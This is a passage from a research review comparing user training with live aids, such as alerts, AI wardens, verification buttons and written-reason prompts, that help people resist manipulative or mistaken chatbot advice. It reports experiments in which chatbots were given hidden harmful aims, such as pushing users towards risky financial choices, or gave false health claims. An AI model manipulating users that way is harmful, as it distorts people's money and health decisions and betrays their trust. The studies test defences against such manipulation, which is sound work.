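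This study comes closest to directly comparing training with live help, and its results favour live help. But the groups averaged only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the briefings. Finding a reliable effect for alerts but not for briefings also does not prove that alerts work better. The figures cover only the manipulative turns, so they do not show whether the alerts also put people off good suggestions.

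Participants could flag any message they considered manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged any of the scripted attempts. Alerts did not reliably increase flagging or the awareness people reported afterwards. People may have seen no point in flagging a message that had already triggered an alert. Even so, the result is the reverse of what Sabour and colleagues found, where one group noticed more manipulation than another but resisted it no better.

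### Detecting manipulation from the text alone

Live disclosure had a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 488 people in the United States asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants began to see tags under its manipulative messages. Clicking on a message highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained how it might work on the reader and named the hidden aim it might serve. The beliefs of people who saw tags moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of people who didn't.

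The software took its tags from the plan the chatbot made before writing each reply, which no real detector would have. When the researchers asked another LLM to find the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with two human judges, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49.

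In the Watchdog experiment, two human judges agreed much better (0.78) on whether a message was manipulative, but the chatbot there was told to manipulate in fairly obvious ways. Smith and colleagues deliberately made theirs subtler. If researchers who know the tactics disagree about where they occur, people who have taken a course in naming them will probably struggle too. A warden can avoid part of this problem, because it can give sound advice about a fund without correctly naming the broker's tactic.

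Everyone in this experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the 78 per cent figure does not measure the harm from false alarms. People may also have reported less change than they felt, as in the experiments with warnings.

### A button for checking the answer

A verification tool lets people check whether a claim has evidence behind it, without judging whether the claim is manipulative. Liao and Sundar tested one in a preregistered experiment with 477 people (*Chat but Verify*). According to a university account (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*), participants thought they were trying out a health assistant. Each asked it one question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

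The assistant was either highly conversational or less so. Participants also saw one of four designs: no verification tool, a small icon warning of possible errors, a check button they had to click to continue, or one they could ignore.

People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar argue that this was because its style made people less inclined to think of it as a machine without human judgement. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check. McVerry reports that nearly half of participants checked when they had the option, and that those who did were also less likely to accept the false claims.

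People who click an optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the compulsory button is the fairer test of checking's effect. All the answers were false, so we can't tell from this experiment whether checking also restores trust in true answers. As with warnings, a company that wants its chatbot to mislead customers has little reason to offer the tool.

### Making people think before they accept

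Some designs make people stop before they take the AI's advice, without giving them new information. This is worth trying because, in the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), merely having access to AI advice that was usually wrong made people almost entirely unwilling to admit ignorance. They answered more questions and got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy made them follow the advice less often and improved their answers.

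*To Trust or to Think* (2021) was an early test of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. It analysed results from 199 people who tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI made suggestions, three-quarters of which were right. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others first faced an obstacle, such as a wait. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time without an obstacle and 48 per cent with one.

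The obstacles did not improve overall performance, perhaps because people also used correct advice slightly less. They also did not remove the harm from wrong advice. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with an obstacle found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people who had no AI.

Requiring written justifications produced a better result in a university data science class. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had just written. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four had planted flaws, including a made-up theory with fictitious references. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a randomly chosen half also had to give a reason each time.

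| Group | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision with a written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

These students became more discerning, whereas the Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's faults mainly rejected more correct answers. But the students' written reasons often had little substance. Those who accepted flawed suggestions gave reasons such as "extra evidence always nice", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. The students accepted sound suggestions as often as before, so they were not simply rejecting suggestions to save effort. They knew their own proposals well, and the AI did not argue when they rejected a suggestion.

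Prompting people to question an AI's work does not always help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but it was reliably better only than the "what if" group, not the group with no prompt. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they rejected good drafts. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt was linked to less accurate feedback than no prompt.

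### How these aids compare with training

No known study has compared a full course with live help, so the comparison has to draw on separate experiments.

| Question | Training | Help during the conversation | What researchers have measured for live help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people have to remember anything? | Yes, sometimes months later | No, as long as the aid is running | Wardens, alerts and thinking prompts: single sessions only |
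| Do people have to notice the threat? | Yes | Not with alerts or compulsory prompts, but they do with an optional button | Alerts changed choices without more flagging; nearly half of people used an optional button |
| Do people depend on another system that may err? | No | Yes, with wardens, alerts and checking tools, but not with a request for a reason | The warden's cost with honest assistants |
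| Does any skill remain without the aid? | Sometimes, mostly on tests like the training | Unknown for wardens, alerts and thinking prompts | One study of an AI fact-checker |

The advantage in memory may not last. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, and most hospital employees barely looked at their phishing training page. Users may find a tool's warnings easier to ignore in the third month than in the first half hour.

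People who rely on a second AI also have to decide whether to trust it. People rated the warden 3.9 out of 5 for trust, although it gave some of them bad advice. Wachowiak and colleagues measured the harm from its unintentional mistakes, but did not test a warden with a hidden aim. When two AIs disagree, the user still has to judge which is right, a skill that a course might teach.

The evidence on lasting skill comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real, discussed them with an AI that steered them towards the right answer, and then judged new ones alone. People were about 21 points more accurate with the AI's help. But their accuracy on the new items they judged alone was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session.

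This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the AI had helped, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. At the end of a session, people may have been tired or still relying on the AI. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Still, there is no sign that people learned to do without the help, even though, over the month, 18 of the 67 became more confident that the AI was teaching them.

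Rani and colleagues found that when the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do better afterwards on fake items they judged alone, but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, while it was helping. The study compared many features of the conversations and did not assign the questions at random. A warden that asked "What would you need to know about the other fund?" might therefore help people more with later decisions they make alone than one that told them which fund to choose, but it might also protect them less at the time.
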